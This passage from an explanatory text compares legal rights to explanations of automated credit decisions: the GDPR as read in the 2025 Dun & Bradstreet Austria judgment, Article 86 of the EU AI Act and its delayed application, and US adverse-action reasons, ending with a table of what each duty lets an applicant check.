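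The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automatic means. A dispute in Austria tested what that right covers. A mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract for €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit.

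CK could see that something was wrong without access to the model, because a very good score can't explain a refusal, but she needed more information to find out what had happened. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna concluded that the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The four-step check above uses this information. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Like pooled letters, but obtained by court order, the list would let CK test whether the formula was the real one.

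In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice answered the Vienna court's questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, ruling that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The Court decided that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed her result could be enough. The applicant in the loan example would then get a letter saying that either savings or a clean record would have led to approval.

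The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, but the Court did not give CK the expert's list to check it with. Instead, a company that claims a trade secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

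The judgment does not rule out disclosing a readable model as the explanation. The Court objected to complex formulas, and a lender that sent three coefficients with a sentence about each would have a good argument that its explanation was complete and intelligible. A company with a black box has to produce a simplified account of the model, and the authority has to work out whether that account is true.

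The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include judging whether someone is creditworthy. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. This condition may limit the right's practical effect, according to an article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society.

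Still, no formula shows what role the system plays. In the French benefits case, it mattered a great deal how closely staff followed the ranking.

Article 86, which grants this right, applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left that date in place but delayed several other parts of the Act, including the rules that define high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III. A working document from the Council of the EU, written while the change was still a proposal, explains that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. On that reading, nobody can use the right before 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will cover a system already in use only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

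### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said in 2022 that a company still has this duty even if it "uses a complex algorithm that it doesn't understand". They conclude that the law requires completely faithful explanations.

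That conclusion goes further than Chopra's words. Reasons such as "no savings" and "arrears" can be specific and true without showing how the model combined them. The applicant can check whether each reason fits the facts, but not whether the reasons were enough for a refusal. The duty is also hard to reconcile with padded explanations. If a lender's rule tests only income, an explanation padded with the applicant's age would give age as a reason, although it made no difference.

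The three duties let a person check different things.

| Duty | Claim about the model | Claim about a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the 2025 judgment | which data the company used and how they affected the result; a full recalculation only if the company, an authority or a court releases the formula | a breach, if the explanation reveals a forbidden factor; an authority or court with the formula could check compliance |
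| Article 86 of the AI Act | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | a breach, if a main element is a forbidden factor |
| US credit law | whether the stated reasons are true of the applicant | a breach, if a stated reason is unlawful |

None of these duties gives an applicant evidence about the world, such as whether the prediction of default was right. To provide that evidence, the lender would have to disclose how often similar borrowers repaid. An applicant who never receives the loan can't test the prediction by waiting, because they have no chance to repay.
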